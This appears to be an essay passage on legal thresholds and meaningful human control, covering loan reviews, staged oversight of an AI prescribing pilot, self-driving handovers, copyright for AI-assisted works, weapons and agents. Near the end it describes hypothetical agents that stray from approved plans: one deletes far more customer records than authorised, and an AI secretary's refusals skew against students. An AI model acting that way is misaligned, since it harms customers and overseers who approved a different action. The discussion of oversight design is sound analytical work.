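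A regulator can often replace one cutoff that has a large consequence with several whose consequences increase gradually. If a review took under 100 seconds, the bank might have to give the applicant written reasons. If it took under 50 seconds, a second employee might have to check the file, and if it took under ten, the bank might have to start again. Someone would still have to defend each number, but getting one wrong would do less damage.

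Smoothing cannot fix a bad measure, however. Kolber stresses that the choice of what to measure comes before the choice between smooth and bumpy. A penalty that rises with every missing second tracks time very precisely without measuring whether the employee was allowed to grant the loan.

### The case for all-or-nothing law

The legal scholar Leo Katz thinks courts have a good reason to give yes-or-no answers. In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Katz and Sandroni (2021) take Kolber as the most effective critic of this practice. The critics think something 60% of the way to belonging in a category should get 60% of the treatment that goes with it. Katz and Sandroni reply that this works only if people can rank the cases in between, at least roughly, and that people generally cannot.

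The bank's three reviewers illustrate the difficulty. In pairwise comparisons, Asha ranks above Ben, Ben above Carla, and Carla above Asha. If the bank must compensate applicants more for worse reviews, it should pay Asha's applicants less than Ben's, Ben's less than Carla's, and Carla's less than Asha's. No three amounts can meet all three conditions.

Katz developed the argument in his 2011 book *Why the Law Is So Perverse*. *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, Levmore's review of the book, retells its main example. A husband and wife reach a hospital after a car accident. One is about to lose both legs, and the other, a passionate pianist, is about to lose a finger. The only doctor has time to treat one of them, and the spouse with the injured legs insists that the doctor save the finger. Then a stranger arrives who is about to lose one leg. The stranger has a stronger claim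 than the pianist. But the spouse with the injured legs can now say that two legs matter more than one, demand treatment, and then give up the place to the pianist again, and so on without end.

Katz connects such circles with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining several people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. Katz compares the legal principles in a case to voters. Sharp categories hide the circles, much as an election between two parties hides that voters as a group might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

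Levmore objects that a group of voters may be unable to avoid inconsistency, but a single decision-maker can give points to each factor and add them up. This seems right for the loan. People could dispute a regulator's weights for time and experience, but the ranking would be consistent.

Yes-or-no rules face the same difficulty, because a regulator that requires 60 seconds and two years' experience has still decided how much of each is enough. Katz's argument is therefore strongest against compensation that depends on the overall quality of a review. It has little force against a scale with a single measure, such as the share of planted errors that an employee catches. It also does not show that the consequences of failing must be severe. Even if nobody can rank Asha, Ben and Carla, a regulator can keep the consequences mild for a bank that narrowly fails the test.

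### Where to cut when the evidence is uncertain

Kolber imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone asked to say where "tall" begins. The task makes no sense until that person knows the line's purpose, such as identifying who can reach a shelf or who could play professional basketball. American jurors face a similar task when they decide whether a driver's recklessness was extreme enough for murder rather than manslaughter, because courts normally do not tell them what sentence each verdict carries.

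Once the consequences are known, the regulator can calculate where to draw the line. Suppose the evidence about a review is incomplete, and let p be the probability that the review was meaningful. If the regulator wrongly accepts a token review, the applicant loses the safeguards for automated decisions. Let A be the harm from that mistake. If it wrongly rejects a real review, the bank has to provide safeguards it did not owe. Let R be the harm from that one.

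The expected cost of accepting the review is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of rejecting it is p × R. Accepting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × A < p × R

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is roughly the standard of proof in civil courts. If wrongly accepting a review is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. (William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives 10/11, or about 0.91.)

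A regulator could use the formula to choose a review time in seconds. Suppose tests show that longer reviews are more often meaningful, in the proportions below.

| Length of review | Share that are meaningful | Equal costs | Wrong acceptance nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | Reject | Reject |
| 40 seconds | 55% | Accept | Reject |
| 60 seconds | 75% | Accept | Reject |
| 90 seconds | 92% | Accept | Accept |

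The evidence is the same in the last two columns, but the line falls below 40 seconds in one and above 60 in the other. So people who disagree about where to set the minimum may agree completely about how employees behave.

The formula also gives a reason to treat the same review differently in Britain and the EU. If the review fails the test, a British bank may lose fairly little because it only has to provide the safeguards, but an EU bank's refusal may be unlawful. If a wrong acceptance costs an applicant £180 on average, the threshold is 0.9 for a British bank that loses £20 from a wrong rejection and 0.5 for an EU bank that loses £180.

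Someone still has to put a number on the loss of a family's home, and the formula doesn't supply that number. The formula is also designed for uncertainty about the facts. People may know exactly what happened in a 40-second review and still hesitate to call it meaningful. In that case, giving a probability of 0.55 that the review was meaningful makes sense only if they think the question has a correct answer they don't yet know.

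A court could scale the outcome to the probability instead of choosing one side. Plea bargaining does something like this. Kolber describes a defendant with a 50% chance of a 30-year sentence who might settle for 15 years. Similarly, if a refusal was 60% likely to have been automated and full compensation would be £1,000, a court could award £600.

On average, this makes the total error larger. Awarding the full £1,000 is wrong by £1,000 in 40% of such cases, an average of £400 per case. Awarding £600 is wrong by £400 in 60% of cases and by £600 in the other 40%, an average of £480. The £600 award still suits someone who cares more about avoiding very large mistakes than about the total. But it would give a careful bank with poor records the same result as a careless one, because the award depends on how sure the court is, not on how much the employee did.

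### How people behave near a line

The review times in the table above would not remain a reliable sign of meaningful review for long. A 90-second review is usually meaningful as long as employees have no reason to aim for 90 seconds. Once 90 seconds becomes the legal minimum, an employee who would have clicked after ten seconds will wait another 80, and far fewer than 92% of the 90-second reviews will be meaningful.

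A minimum can also lead careful people to do less. Suppose four employees normally spend 10, 20, 60 and 150 seconds reviewing a file, an average of 60. The regulator sets a minimum of 30 seconds, and the bank's managers, who want more files finished, tell everyone that 30 is enough. All four now take 30 seconds. The share of reviews that comply has risen from half to all, but the average time has halved.

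People respond to other thresholds in the same way. British firms must register for VAT once their annual turnover passes £90,000, and many keep their turnover just below that. *brackets are a bad way to regulate* argues that brackets encourage people to do only the minimum that qualifies. It cites American law on cocaine trafficking, which sets a mandatory minimum sentence of five years from 500 grams and ten years from five kilograms. A trafficker carrying 4,900 grams therefore faces the same minimum sentence as one carrying 600.

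The post recommends a continuous scale instead, but a badly chosen scale can produce the same crowding. At a wage of £18 an hour, an employee's time costs the bank half a penny a second. If the regulator charges £1 for each second short of 100, each extra second saves the bank 200 times what it costs, so the bank will keep every file open for exactly 100 seconds and the top of the scale will become the new minimum. A lower charge per second would leave banks with a real choice about how long to keep files open, but a different measure would be needed to make employees read them.

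An open standard gives people no number to aim at, so cautious banks may do more than a court would require, and bold ones may do less and hope nobody complains. The regulator will find the bold ones hard to catch because only the bank knows how much a proper review would have cost.

Where a rule combines several conditions, people can also change the circumstances in which it applies. In one of Katz's examples, as Levmore retells it, Charles wants to kill an enemy lawfully. He may kill an attacker in self-defence, but not if he can safely run away. So he arranges for the enemy to attack him in a place with no exit. Similarly, if a rule required bank employees to check an applicant's payslips whenever the bank holds them, the bank could stop collecting payslips.

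### Oversight that loosens in stages

Some rules adjust how much human involvement they require as evidence comes in. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the pilot's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026).

| Patients | What the physician does | Position |
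|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | In the loop |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | On the loop, with a delay |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | On the loop for the system as a whole |

Each boundary is a sharp line. A doctor must approve the cream before patient 100 uses it but not before patient 101 does, though nothing about their skin explains the difference. These lines are easier to defend than a 30-second minimum because they are based on how much evidence has accumulated. If the physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, they can be equally confident that it is below about 0.6%. A boundary at 99 or 101 would have worked just as well, but five prescriptions would have been too few to show that errors are rare.

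Those figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake. If they catch only half, a clean record for the first 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The number of patients alone is also a poor reason to relax the checks, since a system could reach its 101st patient after making 20 mistakes. The stages are safe only if relaxing the checks also requires a low error rate.

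A wrong decision here does fairly little harm. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates. A is therefore low in the formula, so a regulator can accept weaker evidence than it would need for a system that prescribed heart drugs.

A bank could introduce lending software in the same way, with an employee approving the first 1,000 refusals. But under the ICO's draft criteria, refusal 1,001 would be solely automated even if someone reviewed it the next day, because meaningful involvement has to come before the decision takes effect. The bank would need the safeguards ready for that applicant, even if the first stage had gone well.

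### A handover on the road

For cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws the line according to whether an authorised self-driving feature is in control at the time. While it is, the "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could take over, is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company responsible for the feature answers to the regulator for its driving.

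When the car issues a "transition demand", the person has a set period to take over. Their immunity ends when they take control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first. Suppose the period is ten seconds and the person keeps reading a book. They commit no driving offence if the car runs a red light after nine seconds, but they are no longer immune if it does so after 11.

This is about as bumpy as a law can be, but it has the clear advantage that nobody has to work out what percentage of the driving was human. In a crash like the fatal Uber one of 2018, where the warning came just before impact, the car's records should show whether it had issued a demand and how much time was left.

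The design depends heavily on the length of the period. A person who has been reading for an hour needs time to look up, understand the traffic and act. If the period is too short, liability passes to somebody who is only nominally in control, and a manufacturer could escape blame by having the car hand over whenever trouble seemed likely. The Act therefore requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and requires the car to deal safely with a person who fails to respond. "Long enough" is a standard, which regulators must turn into a number for each vehicle before it goes on the road.

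The person in the car either has or has not taken the wheel, but the employee and the software both contribute to refusing a loan, and no alarm marks where one's contribution ends and the other's begins.

### Giving up on apportioning

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose that the law on copyright, patents and liability for harm stop trying to separate human and AI contributions when nobody can tell them apart. They say that modern AI agents have "fluid agency", because their behaviour is partly random and, as the 2025 paper also argued, keeps adapting to the user. A research agent might start to include foreign court cases because its user once showed an interest in them. Nobody could then find out whose idea that was by asking the user or reading a log of the conversation.

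They think having one rule for separable works and another for inseparable ones would not help, because people would argue about which rule applied. Dividing royalties by contribution would lead to disputes over measures such as the number of edits, which users could inflate. They therefore want the law to treat the two kinds of contribution as equivalent whenever reasonable record-keeping fails to separate them.

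Copyright law would presume human authorship. An applicant would name the person who started and directed the work, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a person had reviewed and approved the final version. An opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the system had produced the work "without meaningful human orchestration".

This would reward nominal control. Someone could type a one-sentence prompt, save the log, glance at the resulting 300-page novel and certify it. The records would show that the steps took place, but Mukherjee and Chang themselves say that logs cannot reveal where an idea came from. An opponent would have to prove that the direction was not meaningful, and the applicant would hold most of the evidence. Jason Allen, who used 624 prompts, would probably do well under this system if he agreed to show them.

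The word "meaningful" also brings back the line the proposal was supposed to remove. Courts would have to decide whether the contributions were inseparable and then whether the human direction was more than token. Mukherjee and Chang reject tests of "meaningful control" in others' proposals because such tests require unworkable line-drawing, and their own exception seems open to the same complaint. Their version would still mean fewer disputes, since a court would reach the question only when someone challenged the presumption.

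Mukherjee and Chang do not completely reject measured shares either. They suggest future research on Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining. Suppose a user alone could produce a report worth 20 points, the system alone one worth 50, and the two together one worth 100. The user adds 20 points by going first and 50 by going second, an average of 35. The system's average is 65. If courts could rely on such estimates, as the two hope, courts would have less need to give up on apportioning.

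The proposal is better on responsibility for harm, because there it does not presume that the nearest person was in control. Mukherjee and Chang want to avoid what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which blame for a system's failure falls on a human operator who could do little to prevent it. In high-risk fields they would place strict liability on developers and wider liability on the organisations that use the systems. For common, smaller harms they suggest compensation funds that pay without proof of fault, like the American scheme for vaccine injuries. A loan applicant would not have to show whether the software or the employee caused a wrongful refusal, and an employee who had only a few seconds per file would not take the blame.

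The same one-second approval would therefore make someone an author without making them responsible for harm. One argument for this difference is that a work needs an owner who can license it, while compensation should come from whoever can best prevent the harm. But the difference lets a person claim the benefits of control without its burdens. A legislature could reduce the temptation to do this by holding anyone who certifies a work as its author responsible for its contents, including any libel.

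An exception in the liability rules could also allow nominal control to count again. Organisations would owe less if they could show good practice, including testing, monitoring and "diligent oversight". A bank would naturally offer its employees' approvals as evidence of that oversight, and a court would have to find out what the employees had done before approving.

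## Whether the copyright and de minimis tests can be carried over to human control

Copyright courts have been deciding since the 1880s whether people who work with machines have contributed enough. It is tempting to use their methods to decide whether a person had enough control over a loan refusal or a weapon. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Copyright law turns a human contribution that varies by degree into a yes-or-no status.
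2. Rules on human control have to do the same.
3. A method that solves a problem in one field will solve the same kind of problem in another.
4. Copyright's methods will therefore work for human control.

Copyright law gives yes-or-no answers, but often about parts of a work. In an example from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a journalist whose article includes some AI-generated text can claim copyright in the article as a whole and in the parts the journalist wrote. Courts mostly reach these answers by excluding some kinds of contribution, such as ideas and hard work, and then requiring very little of the kinds that count. They have much less practice drawing a line in the middle of a scale, where a 40-second loan review falls.

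Like the copyright and de minimis tests, rules on human control must give a yes-or-no answer, and lawyers already describe copyright and human control in the same words. The National Law Review's account of the US Copyright Office's report says that a prompt's widely varying results show "a lack of meaningful human control".

The weakest premise is that the copyright and de minimis tests can be carried over to human control. Even if they measure the right thing, their thresholds may not suit it. In England, for example, the blood alcohol limit is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres for drivers but 20 for airline pilots, so applying the drivers' limit to pilots would set the threshold too high.

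### What the two fields have in common

Neither field accepts effort as proof, because effort doesn't show what difference a person made. According to Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look*, a law firm's commentary, the Copyright Office dismissed arguments based on repeated prompting as "sweat of the brow" claims. A bank employee who spends ten minutes on a file but has no power to grant the loan is in a similar position.

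In copyright cases, courts ask which choices were the person's own, as when they credited Napoleon Sarony with the pose and lighting in his photograph of Oscar Wilde. An auditor could ask the same of a loan refusal: who decided that a missed payment mattered, who judged a gap in income to be unexplained and who set the minimum score. The auditor would learn more about human control from the answers than from how many seconds the file was open.

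Both fields also disregard trivial contributions and can use decided cases to develop a line. If a regulator has rejected a five-second review and accepted a three-minute one, a bank knows roughly where the doubtful cases begin, even if the line is still vague.

Copyright and human control raise a similar problem of proof, because the party claiming a human contribution also holds the evidence for it. The artist has the prompts and the bank has the logs, so it is fair to require the party making the claim to produce those records.

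### Where copyright is a poor guide

Copyright grants rights to the person who contributed, while rules on human control protect other people, such as the loan applicant. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), an influential view holds that credit and blame for AI outputs are asymmetrical. Someone who glances at a machine-written libel and publishes it may deserve all the blame, but would earn little credit for publishing a good machine-written poem after the same glance. A test designed to assign credit could therefore be wrong for deciding who must answer for harm.

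The loss from a wrongful refusal falls on one applicant, who had no say in how the bank made the decision. Copyright affects outsiders too, as a defender of the transfer can point out, because an owner can stop everyone else from copying the work for decades. But that loss is usually small and spread over many people.

Copyright law can also divide a work into human and machine parts. A publisher can print the journalist's own paragraphs and leave out the machine's, but a bank cannot split a loan refusal this way. The best reply is that an auditor can still divide the process, by recording which points the software settled and which the employee settled. That record helps to explain the refusal, but the applicant still needs one answer about whether the safeguards apply.

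Responsibility for harm does not need to be divided. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that responsibility "is not a pie". The person who runs a system and the company that supplied it can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so finding one answerable does not reduce the other's duty to explain.

A low threshold does little harm in copyright but can do great harm elsewhere. If a court wrongly protects an unoriginal holiday photograph, other people have to take their own. If a commander's careless click counts as control over a strike, people may die without anyone having checked the target. The error-cost formula would therefore set a much higher threshold for control over a strike than for copyright.

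A test for human control could ask the same questions as copyright but set a higher threshold. Copyright may be moving that way for AI-assisted works, since *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) reports that EU governments broadly agreed in 2024 that protection requires "significant" human involvement. The existing cases still would not help much in setting a higher threshold. They concern telephone listings and eleven-word extracts, so they show the minimum needed for copyright, not how much human involvement a mortgage decision needs.

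Timing is the biggest difficulty in applying these tests to human control. A court deciding who wrote a novel looks back at choices already made, and a novelist who dies the day after finishing it is still its author. Control also requires the ability to step in while the outcome can still change. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act as a "capability standard", which requires that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. The paper adds that regulators can see only procedure, such as whether a bank assigned and trained an overseer, and that procedure is a poor proxy for this ability.

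People can also control a system through choices they made earlier, as a credit manager does by setting its limits. This is the usual reply, but it doesn't help with a reviewer who rightly agrees with the software every time. Copyright courts look for a person's contribution to the work itself, so an editor who reads a manuscript, finds nothing to change and sends it to the printer is not its author. But an employee who studies 50 correct refusals and signs them all may have had full control over every one, even though the review changed none of them.

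The case-by-case method also depends on cases reaching someone who can decide them. An employee who signs 400 refusals a day, 220 days a year, signs 88,000 a year. If one applicant in 10,000 sued, a court would see about nine of those refusals. Regulators can do better by examining a whole practice, as the Dutch authority did with Uber. But the authority fined Uber only in August 2026, according to Xinhua, about four years after the period the fine covered.

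Copyright's method of refining a vague word through a long series of judgments could work for lending, with a regulator's help. It offers little for weapons, because courts rarely review individual military strikes and armies keep much of the evidence secret. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the phrase has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard for weapons.

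### More than trivial, but not enough

The de minimis doctrine carries over well as a reason to exclude token human involvement. If an employee's click could not or did not affect a refusal, a regulator can ignore it and treat the decision as automated.

The de minimis doctrine sets only a lower limit. It rules out trivial involvement, but doesn't establish that anything beyond that is enough. An employee who corrects the applicant's address and checks one payslip has done more than nothing, but the review may still be far too thin to catch a mistake. The regulator needs some other test for involvement above the lower limit.

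Size also needs a different meaning when the test is applied to human control. The court in the Beastie Boys case could compare a six-second sample with the length of the whole recording. But a very small act of control can decide the outcome, since an officer may need only one second to cancel a strike. The employee's one-second click is a token because the employee would have clicked whatever the file contained, and the short time is only evidence of that.

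*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local-government technology body LOTI with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that data protection law may also require human review independently of whether a decision is solely automated. The de minimis test does not measure whether such a review was competent. Baum and Laux likewise conclude that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer.

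### Using control to explain authorship

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, reasons in the opposite direction, using meaningful human control to explain who authored an AI-assisted work. Suppose a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The system's default style may have determined nearly everything else about the picture. If the user regenerates it fifty times, they are only choosing among what the system offers. Cao concludes that the number of prompts, the amount of manual work and the final selection cannot determine authorship by themselves.

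What matters, for Cao, is whether the person's reasons shaped the way the work developed. This has four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The creator weighs those changes and does not just absorb the system's preferences.
- The changes affect what happens next, so they are not explanations invented afterwards.
- The creator can reject the system's direction and start one it did not offer.

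Cao also keeps a modest version of the tracing condition. Somebody must understand what the system did in the work and be able to answer for the main choices.

This account could support Jason Allen's claim more strongly than the Copyright Office's reasoning does. If he kept revising his prompts because each picture changed his idea of what he wanted, that history would count in his favour. A stranger who happened to type Allen's final prompt at the first attempt would have a weaker claim to the same picture, whereas the Office's reasoning would put the two in the same position.

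The paper shows that authorship and control are alike in one respect: for both, it is worth asking whether the result would have been different if the person's reasons had been different. It gives much weaker support for using copyright's tests to judge control, because Cao offers no legal test of copyright and says that the core purpose of control in creative work is neither safety nor accountability.

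Cao also had to change the theory of control to fit art. The original tracking condition works most easily with reasons people already have, whereas artists often discover theirs as they work. A painter who gives up blue because a machine produced a surprising green may be making good use of the machine, but a loan officer whose idea of a good borrower shifts with each day's recommendations is treating applicants inconsistently.

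The reasoning could also become circular. If courts explain authorship by control, and regulators explain control by authorship, neither can use the other's test to decide where to draw the line.

Cao warns that an articulate creator may explain every decision convincingly without having controlled the work. The warning applies equally to human control, since a bank employee can record a good reason for each refusal without having considered any of the decisions.

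### Three cases

The copyright and de minimis tests therefore provide some useful questions but no threshold for human control. Judging control also requires asking whether the person could still change the result. The table applies these questions to three cases.

| Case | Choices the person made | More than trivial? | Power to change the result | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer signs 400 refusals a day | Perhaps none | Varies by file | Until the letter goes | Whether the reviewer catches errors |
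| Operator loses contact with a weapon | Area and target type | Yes | None after contact is lost | How far the situation can change before the weapon stops |
| Manager approves an agent's plan | Goal and main steps | Usually | Only where the agent stops | Whether it stops before irreversible steps |

In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer of the 400 refusals has an average of 72 seconds for each file. Suppose the software marks 60 of its recommendations as uncertain. If the reviewer spends five seconds on each of the other 340, about seven and a half minutes remain for each uncertain one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses systems that flag uncertain predictions for human attention, and warns that people may approve the confident ones without real scrutiny.

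The tests give the same result for the 340 if the reviewer merely confirmed them, because the reviewer made no choice of their own, contributed only trivially, and did not use the power to change the result. The tests may give different results for the 60. If the reviewer studied them and agreed with the software every time, the reviewer would fail a test that requires their own mark on the result, but may still have been in control.

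The bank could settle this by planting ten wrong recommendations in each group. If the reviewer caught nine of the ten among the uncertain files and one of the ten among the rest, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank could then fairly describe the 60 as reviewed and the 340 as automated. But a poor result on the 60 might not be the reviewer's fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overseers need training on cases known to be wrong, and that when they decide, they need to see how confident the system is and why.

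An operator who chooses the area and target type for a weapon, then loses contact with it, has contributed a lot by the standards of copyright. The choice is similar to that of a photographer who hides a camera by a waterhole, frames the shot and lets an animal trip the shutter, and who has a plausible claim to the picture. The operator's contribution is also far from trivial, so both the copyright and de minimis tests suggest meaningful human control. But the operator cannot stop the weapon once contact is lost, which suggests the opposite.

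The ICO's distinction between applying a decision made in advance and making a new one helps a little. When a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, its machine only applies that decision. When a lettings platform's software assesses each person's history, it makes a new decision every time. By analogy, a weapon that attacks any radar on a listed frequency applies the operator's rule, while one that classifies vehicles as tanks or not makes a further decision of its own. This shows whose decision it was, but not whether the control was good enough, since a landmine also applies a very simple rule chosen by a person and still kills whoever steps on it.

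Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* notes that the campaigners at Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks. If a weapon finds five tanks in an area, that could count as one attack that the operator planned or as five that the operator did not see.

Two missions could deserve different answers even if the operator made the same choices in both. Suppose buses enter the area at random, once every three hours on average. If the weapon shuts itself down ten minutes after losing contact, the chance that at least one bus arrives in that time is about 5%. If it keeps searching for six hours, the chance is about 86%. The answer therefore depends on how much the area can change before the weapon stops and on whether the weapon can tell a bus from a tank.

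Some people would object even to the ten-minute mission, because they think a machine should never choose whom to kill. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) suggests that if such arguments succeed, a minimum level of human involvement could be a separate requirement from control. That would be clearer than using the word "control" for both concerns.

A manager might approve a software agent's plan to delete customer records more than seven years old, and the agent might then write a command that deletes records more than seven months old. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch errors in the commands that carry it out.

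Approval may not reveal much about the plan either. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a system in which engineers had to approve a plan before the software wrote any code, and they approved 82% of the plans it generated. The paper notes that approval does not show how carefully anyone reviewed a plan, and that a list of steps does not show which steps rest on guesses.

Copyright law would probably treat the manager like someone who commissions a work. Describing what the code should do, or agreeing to a plan for it, would not make the manager its author. The manager might still have considerable control over the agent, and would certainly have to answer for the lost records. Baum and colleagues argue that a person in this position owes an explanation even if they did everything their role required, though they may not deserve blame.

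Having people approve every step is not a realistic alternative. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on reading an agent's reasoning because it took too much time or attention. One said that following it too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain and recommends placing human decisions where the risk is high or the action is hard to reverse.

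Developers already do some of this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits before delegating a task, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Baum and colleagues propose that the manager write down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should respect and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. The manager would then inspect what happened and revise the instructions. In their example, an AI secretary declines meetings for a research leader. Each refusal looks sensible, but over a week it disproportionately turns away students who need supervision, which the leader would notice only by looking at the refusals together.

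Baum and colleagues admit that this can produce documents and inspections that change nothing. Later inspection also can't restore deleted records if there is no backup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification, not control, if the agent asks only after an irreversible act. The manager's approval is worth much more if the agent must count the records before deleting them, and must stop if the command would remove 90,000 when the plan predicted about 2,000.
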